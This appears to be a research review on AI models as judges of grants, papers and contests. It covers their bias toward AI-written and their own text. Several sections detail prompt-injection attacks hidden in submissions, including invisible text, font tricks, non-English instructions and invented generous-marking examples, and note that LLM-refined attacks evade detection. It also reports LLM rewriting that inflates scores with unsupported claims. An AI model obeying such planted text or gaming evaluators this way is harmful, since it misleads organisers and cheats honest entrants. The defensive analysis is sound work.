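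Popov found that a file name can change a score. Three models marked four texts that Popov had written without AI, 152 times for each file name. The file name was either neutral or attributed the text to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Compared with the neutral name and "Sergey", the names of AI systems lowered the average mark from GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.09 points and from Gemini 4 Argon by 0.20, but raised the average mark from Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.12.

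The name on a file can change the scores of individual texts much more than it changes the average. Claude Sonnet gave an exam answer 0.75 points more when the file name credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but gave a book extract 0.56 points less. Gemini gave the exam answer 0.24 points more under the name Chen than under Sergey, and the book extract 0.35 points less. An organiser that checked only its judge's average bias might find almost none, even if the name on the file changed who won. Four texts are too few to show how common such swings are, and the effect also depended on whether the model received an uploaded file or pasted text.

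All three models marked the 90 AI-written texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI system's name than under a person's. Popov cites earlier studies in which LLMs also favoured work with a human author's name on it. AI judges may therefore resemble the human readers in *Bot or not*, and give the highest marks to AI prose that an entrant passes off as human. Organisers can remove the label effect fairly easily by stripping names, disclosures and file names before the AI judge sees an entry, but this doesn't remove the effect of the prose itself.

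### Disguising the style

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to stop AI judges from recognising their own text. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but when the researchers removed more of the stylistic differences between the two answers being compared, the preference came back. They conclude that judges can recognise their own answers from more than surface wording.

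Part of that preference may not have been about authorship. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment using three models and their correction for weak judges. Two models favoured their own wrong answers about seven points less than other models' wrong answers. Only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own.

Rewriting both answers in the same new style worked better in *Beyond the Surface*. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers to sound more attractive, Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. A research funder could in principle do the same to every proposal before an AI judge reads it, but the rewriting would have to leave every number and claim intact, and the funder would need a secure tool for confidential text. A fiction prize can't use this method because rewriting would erase the prose the judges are supposed to assess.

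Some methods try to reduce own-model bias by changing how the judge works, leaving the entries unaltered. Yang and colleagues had judges pick separate winners for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in models where it was strong. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before a verdict. However, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased the bias.

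These methods all target a judge's preference for its own text, and most of the experiments compared one AI answer with another. The experiments don't show whether the same methods would reduce judges' preference for AI text over human text. Averaging scores from several companies' models wouldn't remove that preference, because the models share it.

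## Can an entrant raise an AI judge's score without improving the entry?

Entrants have two main ways to raise an AI judge's score without improving the entry. One is prompt injection, putting text in the entry that the AI judge follows as an instruction. Most AI conferences forbid it, and technical defences stop much of it. The other is to have an LLM rewrite the entry in a way that AI judges reward. This usually breaks no rule and is much harder to stop.

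### Why an AI judge may follow an entrant's instructions

Markers can separate the organiser's instructions from the entry in the text an AI judge receives, and developers train models to give those instructions priority. But that priority is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in the entry that reads like an order can still change the model's output.

Text planted in an entry can raise an AI judge's score if the judge mistakes its source. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted text in a research paper recommending its acceptance. In its written reasoning, GPT-5 attributed the recommendation to "the user", meaning whoever had asked for the review, and it scored the paper 8 instead of its usual 5. In another paper, they planted a blunt demand for praise. GPT-5 dismissed that demand as untrustworthy in its reasoning, and the score stayed at 5.

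A person would normally notice text meant to sway an AI judge, so entrants hide it. For example, a reader can't see white letters on a white page, but software that extracts the text from the file still picks them up.

### The hidden instructions found in 2025

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The papers were preprints on the public server arXiv, mostly in computer science. Their lead authors came from eight countries and 14 institutions, including Peking University, Waseda University and Columbia University, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nature separately found 18 such papers, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

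Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts on arXiv, but none on four other preprint servers. Ten of the 18 simply demanded a positive review, and three specified in detail what to praise and which trivial faults to mention. Many used nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. The true number is probably higher, because an author could hide text in the version sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper.

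One Waseda co-author defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin replies that an honest trap would expose those reviewers without helping the author, whereas these instructions were consistently requests for favourable treatment. ICML's trap for its own reviewers meets Lin's standard because ICML asked only for random phrases.

Conferences have since adopted severe penalties. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the conference to reject all of an author's submissions for it, "regardless whether all authors knew about it". This stops authors from escaping punishment by blaming a colleague, but a researcher could lose several unrelated papers because a co-author hid one sentence. ICML also records the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals on request. ICLR classifies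 hidden instructions to LLMs as research misconduct.

### How much hidden text changes the score

The instructions that authors have hidden in real papers may often have failed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which GPT-4o reviewed two rejected papers five times each, with hidden text copied from a real preprint. The text had no clear effect, because GPT-4o already gave the papers very high ratings without it. On a larger scale, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports that simple hidden instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many models accepted more than 95% of papers without them. An entrant gains little by manipulating a judge that accepts nearly every entry, and such a judge is no use to the organiser.

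Zhou and colleagues used judges whose scores had more room to change. They took 100 ICLR 2025 submissions and added hidden texts found in real manuscripts, one at a time. They also had an LLM improve a hidden text in up to three rounds, using the judge's reviews as feedback. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Hidden text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
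| Plain demand for a positive review | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 |
| Most effective text from a real manuscript | 8.94 | 9.86 | 6.97 |
| Most effective text after refinement by an LLM | 9.84 | 10.00 | 6.99 |

The plain demand, the most common kind in Lin's search, hardly affected two of the three judges. The most effective real text raised Gemini's scores by 1.91 points, DeepSeek's by 2.80 and GPT-5's by 1.24. The last row somewhat overstates the benefit of refinement, because Zhou and colleagues recorded each paper's highest score across the rounds, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

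In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) tested whether the language of a hidden instruction changes its effect. They hid text in 484 papers that ICML had accepted, instructing the judge, a small Llama 3 model, to reject each one. Average scores fell by 6.2 points out of 10 when the instruction was in English, 5.2 in Japanese and 4.2 in Chinese, but hardly changed when it was in Arabic. An instruction to praise the papers might have had a weaker effect. The results show that an organiser who searches entries only for suspicious English phrases could miss instructions that work.

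Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 tests on NeurIPS and ICLR papers from before November 2022. ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. These rates measure how often the chatbots complied, so they can't be compared directly with changes in score.

Some newer models resist hidden instructions much better. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' reviews of 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers with and without a hidden demand for praise. Among papers that each model originally scored below 8 out of 10, scores rose with the demand for 9.5% under GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and for 9% to 13% under Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the conference. Under Gemini 3 Flash, scores rose for about three-quarters of these papers, and about two-thirds received 8 or more. Gemini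 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, did no better, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance. Some of the 9.5% may be ordinary variation between runs.

None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026. Each test also used at most a handful of hidden instructions, and a model that resists those may still follow others.

### Essays and other entries

*Important: You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students could raise their marks from an AI model by adding text meant to influence it. Five models marked real student answers to 30 questions in subjects including essay writing, chemistry and earth science. The tests assumed that the student knew neither the marking guide nor which model would mark the work. On average, the added text raised the mark in 56.9% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, and direct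 commands raised its marks less than 10% of the time. But a less direct method, which put invented examples of generous marking before the answer, raised Claude's marks for 20% to 72% of answers, depending on the set of questions.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested this risk on 100 essays from an Estonian trial exam. They found that planted text could override GPT-4.1's marking instructions when the prompt had no protection.

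These essay results come from experiments, not from students caught cheating, but people have tried the technique on real automated screening. Lin notes that job applicants have hidden white text in their résumés, which organisations screen much as an accelerator or funder might screen applications.

### Rewriting that breaks no rule

Baumann and colleagues call their version of automated rewriting "paper laundering". They gave an LLM 60 ICLR papers, each with an AI review, and asked it to rewrite them. The rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper and involved no new experiments. They tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

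The rewritten papers used more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues say most of the more substantial changes were invented interpretations that the results did not support. They argue that an author could launder a paper without breaking any conference's policy, because conferences allow LLMs to help with writing. The method itself does comply with those policies, but authors remain responsible for every claim, so one who submits invented interpretations unchecked could still be guilty of misconduct.

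Rewriting also made the abstracts and introductions of different papers 6.5% more similar on average. The exact figure is doubtful because 60 papers make 1,770 pairs, but the reported number is 6,903. If the effect is real, AI judging would gradually lead entrants to write in one style, and those who kept an unusual voice would score lower.

Hatzel and colleagues had an AI model review each of 984 papers, edit it in response and review it again, for ten rounds. In the strictest version, which allowed only superficial changes, 36% of papers ended with a higher score, 42% with the same score and 22% with a lower one.

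The 36% of edited papers that scored higher should be compared with a baseline, because an AI judge's scores vary even when a paper is unchanged. When Hatzel and colleagues repeatedly scored the unedited papers, 27% ended higher and 28% lower. Editing therefore increased the share of higher scores by about nine percentage points and reduced the share of lower scores by about six. The effect was small overall but larger for papers the conference had rejected, of which 42% rose and 19% fell, so weak entries may gain the most.

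Two other prompts worked less well. One used wording based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt, without the parts that might encourage deeper changes, and had no significant effect. The other allowed the editor to fabricate evidence and had a significant effect only on rejected papers. The editor rarely did fabricate evidence, and mostly added material about methods instead. The results may differ from Baumann and colleagues' because Hatzel and colleagues used one medium-sized open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as both editor and judge. Another possible reason is that the deeper changes produced much of the gain in the first study.

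### Honest editing or gaming?

A higher score after rewriting doesn't prove that anyone gamed the judge, because the rewrite may have made the proposal clearer and easier to assess. A good human editor would make many of the same changes. The rewrite might also, or instead, have added phrases that raise an AI judge's score but that people don't notice, which would fit AI judges' tendency to favour AI-written text.

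Human readers could separate these effects, but neither study had people compare the versions. Organisers or researchers would need to give the original to some expert readers and the rewrite to others, without saying which was which, and have AI judges score both. The part of the gain that comes from gaming is then roughly

rise in the AI score − rise in the human score,

with each rise measured relative to how widely that kind of judge's scores vary. If both scores rise equally, the rewriting improved the entry as far as people can tell. If only the AI score rises, the entrant has gamed the judge. A smaller rise among people than among AI judges would indicate a mixture. The readers should also check that the rewrite has not added unsupported claims, because people can be impressed by those too.

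Such a test would need more papers than Baumann and colleagues used. If random error in one human review has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and one person reads each version, it would take about 175 papers to detect a real rise of 0.45 points four times out of five.

In a study by Li, Xiong and colleagues, the share of criticism about clarity was about 14 to 20 percentage points lower for seven of the 12 AI models than for human reviewers. This suggests that if honest rewriting mainly makes papers clearer, it should raise human scores at least as much as AI scores.

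### Which defences work

The simplest defence is to check files for invisible text. Software can look for white or microscopic letters, and a person can confirm a hit by reading the passage, which makes a confirmed hit much stronger evidence than an AI detector's score. But the check misses other kinds of concealment. Li, Xiong and colleagues hid an instruction in visible text by using a font in which the letters on the page differed from the characters stored in the file. Readers saw an ordinary notice, while the model received the instruction.

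An organiser can remove hidden instructions by giving the AI judge only the text a person would see. To do this, the organiser turns each page into an image and extracts the text with text recognition software. Lin suggests comparing this text with the text stored in the file, so that the organiser also learns who tried to cheat. Hatzel and colleagues prepared all 984 of their papers with text recognition, so the method is practical for a large competition, though it can misread formulas and loses figures. It doesn't remove visible instructions, which could be deep in an appendix that nobody reads.

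Neither method works against rewriting, because a rewritten entry contains nothing hidden. A human judge would read the same words that raise its score.

Organisers can also separate the entry from their instructions by marking where it begins and ends and telling the judge to treat everything inside as material to assess. In Li, Filippov and colleagues' tests, warnings of this kind changed marks on honest answers by less than 1%. They reduced the success of most attacks, but planted text still worked more than 30% of the time on average for every model except Claude. In one small model examined more closely, the warning before the student's answer drew attention away from the planted text more than warnings after it.

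A separate model that screened answers before marking did better. It caught 94% of direct commands and 78% of attacks that used invented examples, but attacks of the second kind still succeeded 15% to 23% of the time. Its results on direct commands imply a false positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, in a contest with 1,000 entries and five cheats, it would flag about four innocent entrants along with the five cheats, so somebody should check each flagged passage before the organiser rejects anyone.

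Attackers can adapt to defences against planted instructions. Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek to look for planted instructions in papers before scoring them, and it found 99 out of 100. The average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 the papers had received without an attack. When they had an LLM write new instructions designed to escape notice, DeepSeek found only 24 out of 100, and 30 papers scored more than 1.5 points too high.

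Developers can also build the separation into the model. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes systems that keep trusted instructions apart from submitted content, but notes that researchers had not yet studied them on documents such as papers. In *SafeReview* (2026), Xin, Weng and colleagues trained an AI reviewer against a second model that generated increasingly effective attacks. The reviewer became more robust and kept papers closer to their original ranking. These methods don't address rewriting, because a rewritten entry contains no instruction to ignore.

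Using several AI judges offers only limited protection, since text that manipulates one model often manipulates others. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, instructions refined against GPT-5 also worked on Gemini and DeepSeek, and the average score across all three would have risen from 6.6 to 9.0. Instructions refined against DeepSeek hardly changed GPT-5's score, though, so a wide gap between judges is a good reason for a person to read the entry. A panel offers little protection against rewriting, which Baumann and colleagues found raised scores from all three AI reviewers they tried.

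Human reading of finalists is the only one of these defences that works against both hidden text and rewriting. A person doesn't see invisible text, and an expert can judge whether a polished entry contains a good idea. But these readers never see the entries that the AI judge has already eliminated. If five weak entries reach a shortlist of 20 by manipulation, human judges may reject all five, while the five better entries they displaced remain unread. An organiser that catches the cheats can promote the next entries in the ranking. If entrants used rewriting, there may be no one to disqualify, and the organiser may never learn that the ranking was wrong.

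## What keeps a competition fair when AI both writes and judges?

A polished entry used to be some evidence of ability, because weak entrants usually had to work harder than able ones to write well. AI has removed most of that effort. Organisers can look for other evidence, but every substitute burdens somebody, and using AI judges creates further problems.

### Writing as a costly signal

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signaling in 1973. A signal is informative if people who have the quality judges are looking for can produce it more easily than people who don't.

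Suppose a polished entry adds $200 to an entrant's expected winnings, and writing one takes $100 worth of effort for an able entrant and $400 for a weak one. The able entrant would come out $100 ahead and the weak one would lose $200, so only the able one writes a polished entry. A judge who sees one can infer that an able person wrote it, even if polish has no value in itself. If AI cuts both costs to $5, each entrant gains $195 by submitting a polished entry, and the judge can no longer infer ability from polish.

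The signal worked because the $200 gain lay between the weak and able entrants' costs. Making entry harder for everybody doesn't restore the signal. An extra $150 charge would raise both costs to $155, so both groups would still enter, while a $250 charge would keep both out. A replacement has to cost weak entrants more than able ones.

The old signal was never entirely fair, though. An excellent scientist writing in a third language might also have faced the $400 cost, and AI removes that handicap.

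### Evidence from an online job market

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the theory on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Applicants write a brief proposal and name a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an LLM to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and the site's click records to measure how long the applicant spent on it. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent about a minute and a half per proposal on average.

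Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it usually meant the applicant had spent longer on the proposal, and applicants who spent longer more often finished the job with a five-star rating. From March 2024 onwards, the same difference in tailoring helped only as much as a $15 price cut, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

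The proposals' tailoring scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer use the differences to predict who would do good work.

To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using the earlier data, then removed the written proposals from the model. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Part of that effect comes from price competition, because more able workers tended to have higher costs and could not match the lowest bids. Writing prizes have no price competition, so the percentages don't apply to them.

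*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses 5.8 million applications to study the effects of the AI tool the site launched in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which proposals used it, so people who still did the work themselves lost much of the reward for it. Employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores, whose correlation with hearing back rose by 22%.

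Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, though they call this result preliminary. This is evidence against the market as a whole doing much worse, but the totals could have stayed the same while work moved from newcomers to established workers.

The findings also apply better to pitches and grant proposals than to story prizes. A proposal that took 90 seconds is very different from a novel, and judges of a story prize assess the writing itself, so they lose less when writing stops being evidence of something else.

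### What AI judging adds

Employers on Freelancer.com noticed within months that tailored applications meant less than before, and they gave tailoring less weight. An AI judge with fixed instructions, by contrast, will keep rewarding polish until the organiser changes the model or the prompt.

Entrants can also practise on an AI judge. Someone who guesses which model will judge the contest can score a draft, revise it and score it again a hundred times, which a human jury would not allow. If many entrants do this, their entries will converge on whatever the model scores highly. Times Higher Education reported Rees's warning that a system in which AI agents write and review proposals will end up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". That is a prediction, but in one experiment AI rewriting made research papers more alike, and American proposals with more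 signs of LLM use tend to stay closer to work the agency funded before.

Entrants who don't use AI may lose for that reason alone. Suppose an AI judge adds half a standard deviation to the score of every AI-polished entry, and all entrants but one use AI. If scores follow a bell curve and the contest accepts half its entries, that one entrant's chance of success falls from 50% to 31%. If it accepts 4%, the chance falls from 4% to 1.2%. The same modest preference therefore reduces the entrant's chance by a larger proportion in more selective competitions.

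Some of these entrants will have refused AI on principle, but others will have had less access to it. Parker points out that well-resourced charities can pay for better tools and training, and have more time to refine the output.

### Agents4Science 2025

The fullest trial of AI as both author and reviewer was Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI to be the main author of every paper. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6, according to the organisers' account, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). Human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The organisers accepted 48 after considering both sets of reviews.

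All three models had the same instructions, and their scores correlated at 0.48 on average, but they differed greatly in generosity.

| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average gap from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's typical error was more than half the length of the scale. Its review called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors might have reported only the positive results. The organisers had tried to prevent such errors by refining the instructions until the models' scores correlated well with human scores on past ICLR papers. That could not correct Gemini's overly high scores, because a model's scores can correlate well with human scores even when they are consistently higher.

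Scores alone also couldn't show that a paper was sound. An automated search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in about 56% of the papers. Another check found attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers.

Authors had to declare how much AI had contributed. Papers produced almost entirely by AI at every stage made up 23% of submissions but 15% of accepted papers, which Bianchi and colleagues take as a sign that better work had more human involvement. Chance could easily explain the gap, since about seven such papers were accepted and a process that ignored AI involvement would have accepted about 11.

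The conference can't show whether AI judges treat human writers unfairly, because none of its papers were written mainly by people. It also can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected, because human experts assessed none of the 174 below the cut-off.

### Rules for entrants

Organisers have several ways to make up for what the text no longer tells them.

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | Who bears most of the burden |
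|---|---|---|---|
| Ban backed by a detector | Careless or undisguised AI use | Investigating flags | Innocent entrants whom the detector flags |
| Disclosure | The organiser's ignorance of how entrants use AI | Very little | Candid entrants, if judges see what they disclosed |
| Process evidence | Doubts about who wrote an entry | Time to examine it | Writers who keep no drafts |
| Live questioning | Doubts about whether entrants understand their own entry | Judges' time | Nervous speakers and people using a second language |
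| Limit on entries | Too many entries to read | Good ideas that nobody submits | Prolific entrants, and juniors whom their institution passes over |
| Lottery among qualified entries | Arbitrary choices that look precise | Whatever judges could still tell apart | The best entrants |
| Track record | Dependence on the text | Lost newcomers | People with short or unusual careers |

A ban needs more than disqualification to deter anyone. In the example above, suppose a detector catches one AI entry in five. A weak entrant who uses AI can still expect to gain 0.8 × $200 − $5, or $155. To cancel that gain, the organiser has to impose a further loss of $155 ÷ 0.2, or $775, on those it catches, perhaps by excluding them from later rounds. But a heavier penalty also does more harm to innocent entrants who are falsely flagged, and detectors often flag human text that an AI has polished.

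Asking entrants to disclose AI use takes little effort, but it works only if they aren't penalised for being honest. Readers mark work down when they believe AI helped to write it, so organisers that allow AI should keep disclosures away from the judges. Parker advises funders to state openly that they won't penalise applicants for using AI. Funders would also learn much more from a detailed form than from a single tick-box. Agents4Science, for example, asked how much of the work AI did on the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing, rating each separately on a four-step scale from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

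Process evidence, such as drafts and notes, is more like the old signal because it takes no extra work for someone who wrote the entry and kept their files, while a cheat has to fabricate it. That difference will shrink if AI agents learn to produce a convincing history of drafts, so it is useful to question entrants about their drafts in person. Organisers can reduce the burden by telling everyone at the start to keep their files and then asking only finalists for them. They also need an alternative for people who dictate or write by hand.

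An interview is harder to fake than a written entry, but takes a lot of judges' time. Having two people interview each of the 21,627 applicants for Marie Curie fellowships in 2026 for 15 minutes would take about 10,800 hours of judges' time. Interviewing only two candidates for each of the roughly 1,600 awards would take about 1,600 hours. Interviews suit grants and pitches, where the entrant will have to carry out the plan. They are a weaker test for fiction, because a good novelist may explain their own story badly and a cheat can study an AI-written one beforehand.

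Limits on entries make entrants choose their best idea, though they don't reveal who is able. Science Europe reports that 20 research organisations are using or exploring ways to manage demand, including caps and restrictions on resubmission. A cap may still leave more entries than the organiser wants to read. CRANE allowed each member to lead only one proposal and be named on at most two, but it still let AI reject half of the proposals.

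Some limits apply to institutions instead. UKRI let each research organisation lead only one bid in a recent doctoral training competition. Salmon cites a UKRI-commissioned review that identified two hazards: universities have to do the sifting themselves, and they may do it with less experience or more bias than the funder would.

Organisers can also reduce anger over limits on reapplying by announcing them well in advance. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, Munger suggests that academics resisted the ERC's limits because they would have lost their own chance to apply that year, when many might already have started writing.

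Choosing winners by lottery means accepting that judges can't separate the leading entries. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* argues for one because so few Marie Curie proposals now fall below the quality threshold. A draw among all that pass would give nearly every applicant the same chance, around 8%, and discard most of what the reviewers had learned. If the draw covered only the top 15%, each proposal in it would have about a 50% chance.

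A lottery among qualified entries gives entrants less reason to keep refining their work for the judge, because more polishing gains nothing once an entry has qualified. However, a lottery rewards anyone who submits many adequate entries, which AI makes easy, so it also needs a limit on entries per entrant. It would make little sense for a prize meant to honour the best story.

### Choosing people by their record

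Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use* reports that Rees and Wilsdon recommend interviews, portfolios and giving more weight to the research team and its record. According to Times Higher Education, they would have AI profile each candidate's publication impact, collaborations, range of methods and career path. The AI could then help shortlist candidates whose record matches the claims in their application.

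A good track record takes years to build, so a weak researcher can't produce one on demand. The main objection to judging by it is that it favours established researchers. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a related problem with rewarding readiness. A researcher who wants to know how AI news systems serve a small language has no dataset, agreed measures or partner organisation, while a rival who studies an English-language system already has data and early results. If readiness keeps deciding the competition, the lack of earlier research on the small language will keep it poorly studied.

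Rees and Wilsdon recognise the danger. RoRI says such systems need care to avoid concentrating money on the already successful, and transparency to avoid worsening biases against early-career researchers and less prestigious institutions. Rees would judge a person's record by what is appropriate for their career stage. That helps a junior researcher with a short record, but not someone who has changed fields or worked with little support.

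An applicant's record may also be a less reliable guide than it looks. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the information employers could see about Freelancer.com applicants outside the proposal, such as their reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A scientist's publications are more informative than a star rating, but AI is making them easier to produce too. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports that the preprint server arXiv has capped individual submissions amid concern about low-quality AI output. A funder that counts papers to avoid relying on AI-written proposals could still end up rewarding the use of AI.

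Funders can limit the harm by reserving some of the money for newcomers and judging them mainly on ideas and interviews. CRANE's milder rule lets the panel favour early-career researchers only to settle ties. Contests meant to discover unknown writers can't use track record at all.

### Rules for judging

Hiding names, file names and AI disclosures from judges takes very little effort and protects both unknown entrants and those who admit using AI. It conflicts with funding by track record, but a funder that wants both can score the ideas anonymously first and then look at the applicants' records.

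Showing an AI judge each pair of entries in both orders exposes position bias, but it doubles the number of comparisons and can't reveal a preference for AI prose. An AI-written entry that benefits from such a preference may win in both orders, and the verdict will then look firm to the organiser.

The organiser has to test the AI judge beforehand on matched entries to find out whether it prefers AI writing. The organiser could take unpublished entries from before ChatGPT's release, with the writers' consent, and have several LLMs write versions with the same content. The AI judge and human readers would then choose between the versions without knowing who wrote them. If people pick the AI version half the time and the judge picks it 65% of the time, the judge has a preference that people don't share. Detecting a gap that large four times out of five would take about 170 pairs, with one human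 and one AI verdict on each. A research funder could manage this, but it would be a heavy burden for a small story prize. The organiser should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

A panel of different models reduces the effect of each model's preference for its own writing, but not of a preference they all share for AI-written text. Suppose three models judge every entry, and each adds 0.6 points to text it wrote. An entry by one of them gets the bonus from only one judge, so its average rises by 0.2. If all three add 0.6 points to any AI-written text, the average rises by the full 0.6, and adding more such models changes nothing. Replacing two of the three models with human judges, with all judges weighted equally, lowers the increase to 0.2, provided the people don't have the same preference.

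People should also check what an AI judge rejects. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes how the la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona screens biomedical proposals with three algorithms. In one round, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals as having little chance of funding. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 of these, more than a third, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Only 34 of the 638 proposals that went on to specialist review won funding. Even if the 46 were as good as the rest, relying on the algorithms alone would probably have denied grants to two or three of them. The human check greatly reduced that risk but limited how much work the algorithms saved, since specialists still had to review 89% of the proposals.

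Organisers with less time can have people decide only the borderline cases. This catches entries that would pass in one run of the model and fail in the next. It misses original entries that the model marks far too low, so people should also read a random sample of the clear rejections. If they read 60 and would have kept none of them, the rate of wrongful rejection among all the clear rejections is probably below 5%.

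Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but only for entrants who know that an AI rejected them. They also tend to favour confident people with time to complain. AI makes appeals as easy to write as entries, and if everyone appealed, AI judging would save the organiser no reading. One workable rule would let each entrant request a single human reading of the original entry, with no new arguments allowed.

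Having no appeals procedure can cause longer delays than having one. When Times Higher Education reported that CRANE would reassess its applications, the network was already more than three weeks past the date it had set for announcing results, and the first projects were due to start that month.
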